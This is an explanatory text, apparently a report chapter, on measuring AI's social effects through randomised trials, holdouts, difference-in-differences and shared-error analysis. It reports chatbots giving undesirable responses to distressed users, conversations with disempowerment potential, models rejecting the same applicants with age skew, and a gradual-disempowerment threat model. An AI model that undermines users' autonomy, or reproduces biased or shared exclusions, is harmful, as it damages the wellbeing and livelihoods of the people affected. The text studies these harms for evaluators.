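OpenAI also estimated that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer undesirable responses in mental health conversations than the August 2025 version. A developer has more control over how its model responds than over how many people arrive in distress. But OpenAI itself defined what counted as a desirable response, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these figures shows what happened to the users afterwards.

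### What a rate can't show about causes and trends

The rate of distress among a chatbot's users doesn't show that the chatbot caused their distress. Some people have psychotic episodes whether or not they use ChatGPT, and a lonely person may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else. Comparing users with the general population wouldn't show the cause either, because people who seek help may differ from those who don't, as with the tenants' service. To find out what the service contributed, the council would need the kinds of comparison that the next section describes.

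Even a change in the rate can mislead if the users have changed. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania had stayed at 0.07%, their number would have risen from 560,000 to 630,000 with no change in the risk to each user. If the extra 100 million people had shown these signs half as often as the rest, the overall share would have fallen to about 0.066%, even though nobody was better off.

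Sharma and colleagues found a trend that is hard to interpret for this reason. In user-rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers applied the same classifiers to the whole period, so a change in measurement is unlikely to explain the trend. People had also begun to discuss riskier subjects, but that doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

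The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the new models alone probably don't explain it. It continued gradually over several months, and a change caused only by the models should have appeared more suddenly. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started sending feedback.

Better models could even have caused part of the rise. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If the next model makes half as many mistakes, and complaints fall to 250, users rate only 750 conversations. If 20 of these still have disempowerment potential, their share has risen from 2.0% to 2.7% with no change in their number. Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations of this kind but do not conclude which of them caused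 the rise.

The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. A random sample of all conversations would avoid the problem that rated ones come only from users who choose to give feedback. A developer could still run the same classifier on a new random sample each month and keep only the totals. When it introduced a better classifier, it would need to keep running the old one for a while to tell how much of any change came from the new measurement. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with its earlier ones because its definitions and methods are still changing.

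## How can one tell whether the system caused the change?

Suppose that in September 1,000 people start using a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner. On average they rate their wellbeing at 6.2 out of 10. In January the chatbot's users average 5.9. The chatbot may have made people unhappier, but other things could explain the drop.

One alternative explanation is that people chose to use the system when their lives were already getting worse. They may download an AI companion after a break-up or a redundancy, for example. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that surveyed 2,149 people in four countries up to four times over a year. The researchers suspect that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Repeated surveys can show whether people turned to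 chatbots before or after they became lonelier. But someone who loses a job in March might use a chatbot more in April and feel lonelier in June, even if the chatbot did no harm.

*Outside events* can also lower wellbeing. In much of the world January is colder and darker than September, and many people have just spent too much on Christmas.

Finally, the average depends on which users stay. Suppose 600 of the users started at 7 and the other 400 at 5. If 300 of the happier ones leave, the average falls from 6.2 to 5.9 even though nobody's wellbeing has changed.

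Researchers can avoid this last problem by following the same people, but only if those people keep answering. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and got answers from only 439 about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, but the 743 people who didn't return could have changed that result in either direction. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing people, but the correction works only if they modelled correctly why people dropped out.

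### Randomised tests

The best way to rule out these explanations is a *randomised test*, which software companies often call an A/B test. The developer assigns each user at random to version A or version B and compares the results. Lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group, and January affects both groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would normally produce, the likely cause is the difference between the versions.

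Detecting a difference between two versions of a system can take a lot of people. Suppose 12% of tenants fall behind with their rent after using version A of the council's service and 10% after using version B. The developer would need about 3,800 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. To detect a difference of one percentage point, it would need about 16,000 in each.

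The developer also has to count every tenant in the group it assigned her to, even if she hardly used her version. If it dropped the people who ignored version B, the rest would again be people who had chosen to use it. And it should assign each tenant to one version instead of assigning each conversation separately, because if a tenant talks to both versions, the developer can't tell which one affected her rent.

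A test that compares two versions of a system shows only which is better. If both versions make people lonelier by the same amount, the test will show no difference. To detect that harm, the developer needs a comparison group that uses the system less or not at all.

### What a short test misses

A short test can miss slow effects. A bad answer won't get someone evicted within two weeks, and a habit of asking a chatbot before every decision may take months to form. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that social media users take about three months to adjust to a change in how a platform ranks posts, so a two-week test would end while they were still adjusting. Developers sometimes use early measurements to predict later outcomes, which helps only if the two are correlated.

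Other effects appear at once and then fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared people who had a single session with an AI to people who talked to one for a month. The researchers adjusted the model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood at first, but the benefit shrank with each session. After a month it had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health. A developer who had tested it for only one afternoon might have wrongly concluded that it would make people happier over time.

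A test can also go wrong if one version drives people away. Suppose each version has 1,000 tenants, of whom 120 are behind with their rent. Version B irritates 60 of those 120 so much that they leave and ignore the follow-up survey. Among the remaining 940, only 60 are behind, or 6.4%, compared with 12% for version A. Version B seems to have nearly halved arrears, but only because the survey missed half the tenants who were behind. The council could avoid this mistake by measuring arrears from landlords' records, which include people who have left.

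### Holdout groups and why firms drop them

To measure slow effects, the developer can keep a *long-term holdout*, a small random group of users who stay on the old version, or go without the system, for months or years. The holdout also measures the combined effect of many changes. A developer might release thirty changes in a year, each of which raised ratings a little in its own short test. The total gain could be much smaller than the sum of those thirty gains, because some will have been luck and others will fade or overlap.

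However, somebody has to keep the old version running for the holdout, and if the new one is better, the people in the holdout lose out for as long as the test lasts. A smaller holdout affects fewer people but gives less precise results. If the tenants' service had 40,000 users and about 12% were behind with their rent, a holdout of 400 people would give a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points on the estimated effect. With 2,000 people it would be about 1.5 points, but the council would be withholding a possibly useful service from 2,000 tenants.

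The "control traffic" that some practitioners described to Leest and colleagues is one form of holdout. Besides the regulatory and business obstacles already mentioned, practitioners said that experiments got less priority when they were costly and the expected effects were small. Some early-stage teams preferred to spend their time building models. This is understandable, since a holdout may take a year to produce a result and may show that the year's work had little effect.

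### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger randomised trials of how chatbots affect people's social lives. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

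Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely on average but socialised slightly less. The trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues say holidays or the season could explain both.

Randomisation should have allowed a firmer conclusion about the differences between voice and text. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person chatted. But the type of chatbot affected how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice 6.16. The adjustment therefore compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users, which brings back the differences between people that random assignment had removed.

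The MIT Media Lab's abstract for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* gives a different result for a trial of the same size and design, in which none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The adjustment may be part of the reason. It is safer to conclude that, at about five minutes of use a day, the trial found no reliable difference between these kinds of chatbot.

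In both accounts, people who used the chatbot more did worse. In the March version, they were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their levels at the start. But nobody assigned them to chat for longer. A participant who quarrelled with a friend in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and had more time for ChatGPT as a result.

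The trial had other limits. The researchers first measured dependence and compulsive use after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so they would have missed any effect in the first few days. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial gives little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose product they were testing.

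### Paying people to stop

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) makes the comparison that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who used it for at least 15 minutes a day, met the other criteria and would give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They grouped these users by how much and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomly assigned the members of each group to abstain for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked AI websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent during the abstention period.

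The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is stronger evidence that ordinary use affects people's social lives than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because people here were randomly assigned to use AI less. Asking the control group to abstain for a day was also sensible, because it meant that everyone in the trial was willing to stop.

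But the participants knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better and report that they do. They may also have made a special effort to see friends during those two weeks. People who would refuse $40 a week to go without AI, perhaps because they depend on it most, were not in the trial. Stopping for two weeks may also have a different effect from never having started.

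Choosing to seek emotional support from a chatbot may change its effect. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on another 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same topics and the same types of voice and text. Participants assigned to personal topics used 43.1% of their conversations for emotional support on average, compared with 9.6% for those who could talk about anything. The support was better only for people who chose it, although even those who didn't choose it changed their preferences about where to seek support. If choice does change the effect, a trial that tells people to confide in a chatbot could underestimate the benefit to those who would do so anyway.

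### Changing what people see on X

Outsiders can sometimes run a randomised test without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It tested whether seeing hostile political posts makes people colder towards supporters of the other party.

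Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, the ranked list of posts that X shows each user. A language model checked the political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The extension then rearranged the feed before the participant saw it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes two experiments, each with its own control group whose feeds stayed the same. Both had three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of changed feeds. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

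| Experiment | People who finished | Hostile posts seen, compared with control group | Effect on warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More hostile posts | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

The two experiments had opposite results, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. Each result is uncertain on its own, since both intervals come close to zero. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so it's unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 406 did not finish, but Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the changed feeds had caused them to drop out.

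Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad when the extension asked them as they scrolled, but the survey the next day found no significant difference in emotions. The experiment can't show how long the change in warmth lasted. It also covered only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser, saw at least some political posts and took part in the months before an election.

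The 2024 version found no significant change in how much people used X, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. If that is right, a company that judged the new ranking by time and likes would have rejected it.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial with a similar browser extension, which changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They analysed 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to keep their ordinary feeds or get one of five new ranking methods. One method promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and another added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

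Taken together, the new methods reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of this came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 points. It also rose by less than in the one-week experiment, but the two trials used different ranking methods, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the effect fades.

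The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. Besides the fall in hostility, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and they spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. The trial found no effect on wellbeing. The paper reports the fall in hostility as significant at the 5% level, so it may not survive a Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes. But the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction. The team's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the change small and says the surveys inside the feed showed no effect.

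Many people also stopped answering the surveys, with responses falling from 16,823 in the first to 3,739 in the last. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed, but they could compare only the characteristics they had measured.

### When users affect one another

The trial by Stray and colleagues used a browser extension, so it couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Politicians and journalists might write less hostile posts if hostile posts stopped spreading, and users might share different things with their friends. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to reduce hostility further.

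Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Interference can make a randomised test give the wrong answer, however many people take part. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so 10% succeed. A developer gives 50 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that improves their applications, and their success rate rises to 15%. Together they get 7.5 jobs on average instead of 5. The other 950 applicants compete for the remaining 92.5 jobs, and their success rate falls to about 9.7%.

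The test shows a gain of about 5.3 percentage points. But there are still 100 jobs, so the assistant has only changed who gets them. The table shows what would happen as more people used the assistant, assuming it always makes a user about 1.54 times as likely to succeed as a non-user.

| Applicants with the assistant | Success with it | Success without it | Gain in the test | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
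| 50 | 15.0% | 9.7% | 5.3 points | 10% |
| 500 | 12.1% | 7.9% | 4.3 points | 10% |
| 950 | 10.2% | 6.6% | 3.6 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | no such applicants | no test possible | 10% |

An applicant is better off with the assistant than without it at every stage, but once everyone has it, nobody has gained. Better applications could bring a real benefit if they helped employers fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, but this test couldn't distinguish filling those jobs from taking jobs from other people.

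Interference can also hide a benefit. If tenants pass on the service's advice to neighbours in the control group, both groups will do better and the difference between them will shrink.

### Randomising whole towns

The usual remedy is *cluster randomisation*, which means randomly assigning whole groups of people who affect one another, such as towns, schools or markets. If the developer gives the assistant to every applicant in half the towns, and people look for work only where they live, about 10% of applicants will succeed in each set of towns, and the test will correctly show no gain.

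The price is statistical power, because people in the same town have a lot in common. If a factory closes, hundreds of them lose their jobs together. The number of independent people who would give equally precise results is roughly:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*N* is the total number of people, *m* is the number in each town, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between towns. With 20 towns of 500 people and a *ρ* of 0.02, the 10,000 people give an estimate only as precise as about 910 independent people would. If about 10% of them find jobs, the margin of error on the difference between the two sets of towns is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 if their outcomes were independent.

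Recruiting more people in the same 20 towns hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1,000. Spreading the same 10,000 people over 40 towns would raise it to about 1,670. But smaller clusters may reintroduce interference, because people are more likely to apply for jobs across the boundary.

The developer can also vary the share of applicants who get the assistant from town to town, giving it to nobody in some towns, half the applicants in others and everyone in the rest. If applicants without the assistant do worse in towns where half have it than in towns where nobody does, the assistant is probably harming those without it.

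### Staggered rollouts and difference-in-differences

Often nobody has randomised who gets a system, but it reaches some places before others. Suppose the council opens its service in the north of the city in January and plans to open it in the south a year later. These are the shares of tenants behind with their rent.

| District | Before January | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (has the service) | 12% | 17% | +5 points |
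| South (no service yet) | 10% | 16% | +6 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1 point |

The north is doing 5 points worse than it did before, and it ended the year 1 point worse than the south. *Difference-in-differences* compares the north's 5-point rise in arrears with the south's 6-point rise, which suggests that the service reduced arrears by 1 point. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the districts and of events that affected both equally, such as a rise in rents.

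The method depends on the *parallel-trends assumption*, which here means that without the service, arrears in the north would also have risen by 6 points. Nobody can observe whether that is true. It would be false if a large employer in the south closed that year, because the closure would raise arrears there and make the service look better than it was. It would also be false if the council started in the north because a temporary crisis had pushed up arrears there, since they would probably have fallen anyway.

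The estimate also depends on whether the trends are compared in percentage points or in proportions. Arrears in the south rose to 1.6 times their earlier level. If arrears in the north would have risen by the same proportion without the service, they would have reached 19.2%, and the service reduced them by 2.2 points instead of 1.

The council can check whether the two districts followed similar trends in earlier years. If they didn't, it shouldn't trust the result. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but something else could still have affected only one district after the launch.

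*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied the method to Reddit posts, after matching users of AI companions with similar people who didn't use them. Companion users came to express more emotion and grief and to focus more on other people, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching on earlier posts can't rule out that a sudden change in someone's life caused the difference. A person who downloads a companion the week after a bereavement would probably have written more about grief and loneliness even without it.

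When districts start using the service at different times, the analyst also has to choose carefully which ones to compare. Suppose the service makes arrears 1 point higher than they would otherwise be during its first six months in a district and 3 points higher during the next six, and nothing else changes. The north starts in January and the south in July. Between the two halves of the year, arrears rise by 2 points in the north and 1 point in the south. An analyst who compared the south with the north would conclude that the service had reduced arrears in the south by 1 point, although it had raised them in both districts. It is safer to compare each district only with those that haven't started yet, as two of the analyses of AI use at the software company did with developers. This is no longer possible once every district has the service.

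If the council can't open everywhere at once, it should draw lots for the order. Then it has no reason to expect arrears to be rising faster in the districts that go first, though with only a handful of districts, the early and late ones may still differ by chance. It has to decide this before the first opening, and it should leave enough time between openings for slow effects such as evictions to appear.

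## What appears only when many users or systems are taken together?

The comparisons so far cover one system at a time. But some harms depend on how the decisions of several systems, or many uses of one system, combine. These *system-level effects* can get worse while every company's own figures stay the same.

A few of these problems, such as the run on the council's hardship fund, show up in simple totals. Errors that several systems share are harder to find, because they can leave every total unchanged.

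### Three employers with the same error rate

Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, all three employers reject about 8 people (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%), but if they all use the same model, they reject the same 200 people (20%).

| Employers that reject a person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all use the same model |
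|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

Each employer rejects 200 people in either case, so an auditor who checked every decision at one of them would find the same 20% error rate. All three error rates would also be the same whether the employers had 200 rejected applicants in common or none, so the auditor has to compare the lists of rejected applicants to see whether the same names appear on all three.

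There are 600 wrongful rejections in both cases, but with a shared model all 600 fall on the same 200 people. This matters because a first job offer usually changes a person's life more than a second.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a measure in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They record which systems get each case wrong, then compare the share of cases that every system gets wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent. They do the same for the cases that every system gets right. Outcomes are *homogeneous* if both shares are higher than expected.

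They applied the measure to commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, comparing three competing systems on each of eleven datasets. On all eleven, the systems failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table gives three examples, where the expected share is the product of the systems' error rates.

| Task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
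|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising emotions in faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving one system did little for the cases that every system got wrong. When a company improved its system, on average only about 10% of the improvement was on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. In the last task in the table, Amazon cut its error rate by 2.5 percentage points in a year. Its system corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that both competitors got wrong.

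Systems can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each of the three employers wrongly rejects 50% of people with unusual careers, who are a quarter of applicants, and 10% of the rest. Each still wrongly rejects 20% overall. But even if their errors were independent within each group, about 3.2% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three, four times the 0.8% in the table. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty could explain their results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme.

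People make shared errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, the judgements of two dermatologists were even more alike than those of two AI models. But on the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared failures did not vary significantly with skin tone.

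### Language models tend to make the same mistakes

An employer that buys a different model from its competitors may still share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

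*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten companies before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants for a job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other one. Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model's preference had been an independent coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

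Much of the extra agreement probably comes from a real improvement, since the applicants' skills and experience explained more of the models' choices after post-training. An employer would therefore have good reason to prefer the post-trained model, even though more people would be turned down everywhere if every employer used it. But some of the agreement was related to age. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35. The applicants' profiles were short and artificial, so these rates may not apply to real hiring.

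*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3.4 million real applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The data came from pymetrics, a company that scores people on how they play a set of online games. The company's software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually rejected those applicants without further review.

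Of the people who applied for four positions, the software recommended against 10% for all four. Of those who applied for ten, it recommended against 4% for all ten. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found more people rejected for every position than they would expect from independent decisions. One reason is that applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so a poor performance can count against them for most of a year.

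For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied matched what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that a shared vendor makes a difference, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the researchers had made the invented applications about equally appealing, which removed differences in quality that would normally lead employers to agree. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well the rejected pymetrics applicants would have done the jobs.

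They then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. All 939 people with usable results were recommended by at least 52 models. But when the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, applicants had to apply for 25 before their chance of being rejected by all of them fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

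### Does a shared model make applicants worse off?

Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers used randomly chosen language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the decisions had been independent. This higher exclusion rate doesn't prove that applicants as a group are worse off.

They then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one job to fill. Every job was filled, whichever models the employers used. When all the employers used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled a person's chance of a job under a shared model, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. A shared model therefore reduced the advantage of people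 with the time to apply everywhere. But employers did worse, because the applicants human reviewers had rated highest were less likely to be hired.

An evaluator should therefore measure how many people get jobs as well as how many are rejected everywhere, and follow the same people over time. If 60 people compete for 30 jobs, 30 will always go without one, but it matters whether the same 30 miss out every year.

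### Individual gains and collective narrowing

Shared tools can also make people's work more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. They were randomly assigned to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

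Access to five ideas raised stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included whether the story could become a publishable book. Writers who had scored lowest for creativity on a word test beforehand gained most, while those who had scored highest gained little.

But the stories also became more alike, which a reader couldn't notice from a single story. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding and measured its similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but they are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI.

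Writers who each chose their own model and prompts might produce more varied work than these writers, who all got ideas from GPT-4 in the same way. But the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that writers who learn that AI ideas earn better ratings have a reason to use them more, which could reduce variety further.

There is similar but weaker evidence from science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

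The researchers measured the range of topics by turning papers into embeddings and drawing batches of AI papers and of other papers. For each batch, they calculated the *knowledge extent*, the distance from the batch's central point to the paper furthest from it. The median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The papers citing a single AI paper covered a slightly wider range than those citing a single non-AI paper, so the narrowing was visible only across many papers together.

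The paper's summary says that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. That claim goes beyond the measurement, which compares AI papers with other papers rather than science with and without AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could all cluster around a few topics while science as a whole covered as wide a range as before. Papers that use AI may also look more alike because their abstracts share technical terms. Hao and colleagues think AI attracts researchers to subjects with plenty of data, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

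If that is right, AI could widen research when it supplies missing data. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. Whether AI narrows a field may therefore depend on which tool researchers use and what had been limiting their work.

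### When a system produces its own evidence

In the hospital example, correct predictions looked wrong because doctors acted on them. The opposite can happen in a *feedback loop*, where a system's outputs change later data so that a worthless prediction looks right.

Suppose the council uses a model to decide where to send its housing inspectors. In both the north and the south of the city, one home in five has a serious fault. In the first year the inspectors make 500 visits to each district and, by chance, find 110 faults in the north and 90 in the south. From then on the model divides 1,000 visits a year between the districts in proportion to the square of the number of faults found in each the year before, so that it concentrates on the district that looks worse.

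| Year | Visits, north | Visits, south | Faults found, north | Faults found, south | Share of faults found in the north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 3 | 692 | 308 | 138 | 62 | 69% |
| 4 | 832 | 168 | 166 | 34 | 83% |
| 5 | 960 | 40 | 192 | 8 | 96% |

If the council judges the model by the share of recorded faults in the district it ranked worse, the model seems to improve every year. Every recorded fault is real, so an auditor who checked the inspectors' reports would find no errors. If the model had instead divided the visits in proportion to the findings, the split would have stayed at 55 to 45, and the council would never have discovered that the imbalance was due to chance.

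The rate of faults *per visit* reveals the problem, because it is 20% in both districts. But by year 5 inspectors visit the south so rarely that the margin of error there is about 12 percentage points. The council should therefore set aside some visits each year, perhaps 100 in each district, for homes it picks at random rather than with the model.

Hiring software could create a similar loop. To train each of its models, pymetrics used at least 50 of an employer's current staff as examples of people to recommend. If the employer hires the people its model recommends and later retrains the model on them, the new model may favor the same kinds of people as the old one. Bommasani and colleagues did not test for this, but they cite research finding that long unemployment reduces a person's chance of an interview. People whom several employers wrongly reject may therefore find it harder to get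 hired, which would make the rejections look justified in later data.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to a whole society. They think people could slowly lose their collective influence over the economy, the state and other important institutions, and that this could lead to an existential catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause it, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. The situational disempowerment described earlier differs in that it concerns one person's beliefs and choices.

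Each decision to automate a job may be sensible, but together these decisions could reduce workers' bargaining power. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments could need people less, and people with less money and power find it harder to win laws that protect them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive.

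An argument on this scale is hard to test, but it does suggest things to measure.

| Indicator | Change that would support the argument | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income paid as wages | A lasting fall, largest where companies use the most AI | Foreign competition or weaker unions |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | A fall, followed by less public spending on health and education | Tax reform or an ageing population |
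| Share of AI-assisted official decisions that a person reviews | A fall, with reviewers also overturning fewer decisions | More accurate software |
| How closely new laws follow public opinion | A weaker link as officials rely more on AI | Lobbying or a divided parliament |

None of these would settle the question alone. The argument would be stronger if several got worse together and became harder to reverse, and weaker if wages fell as a share of income but voters still secured higher taxes on profits and better public services.

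The main reply is that institutions adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will advance without interruption while people lose influence. But a slow change gives voters, unions and courts time to notice and interrupt it. A defender of the argument could answer that these groups can respond only while they still have influence, and may not notice a loss that no single decision causes.

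New York City responded to hiring algorithms in 2021 with a law requiring bias audits, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found the law had limited effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The case shows why researchers should check whether new rules change outcomes instead of counting them, though one weak law isn't enough to conclude that institutions in general will fail to adapt.

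### The data that nobody holds

To measure shared errors in hiring, an evaluator needs to know which employers each person applied to, what each employer decided and which model it used. The evaluator also needs a way to match each person's records across employers, such as a coded identifier, and data on a later outcome that shows whether the rejections were mistakes.

Adding employers' figures together can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may investigate when this ratio is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8, by a statistically significant margin, in 10.6% of positions. Combined figures also can't show how many people were rejected everywhere they applied.

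An employer normally sees only its own decisions. It has little reason to look further, because no single employer is responsible for the people they all reject. Privacy rules and trade secrets discourage employers from sharing recruitment data, and competitors may worry that pooling it will look like collusion. The American government collects annual figures on the make-up of large companies' workforces, but these are anonymous totals that can't be linked across employers.

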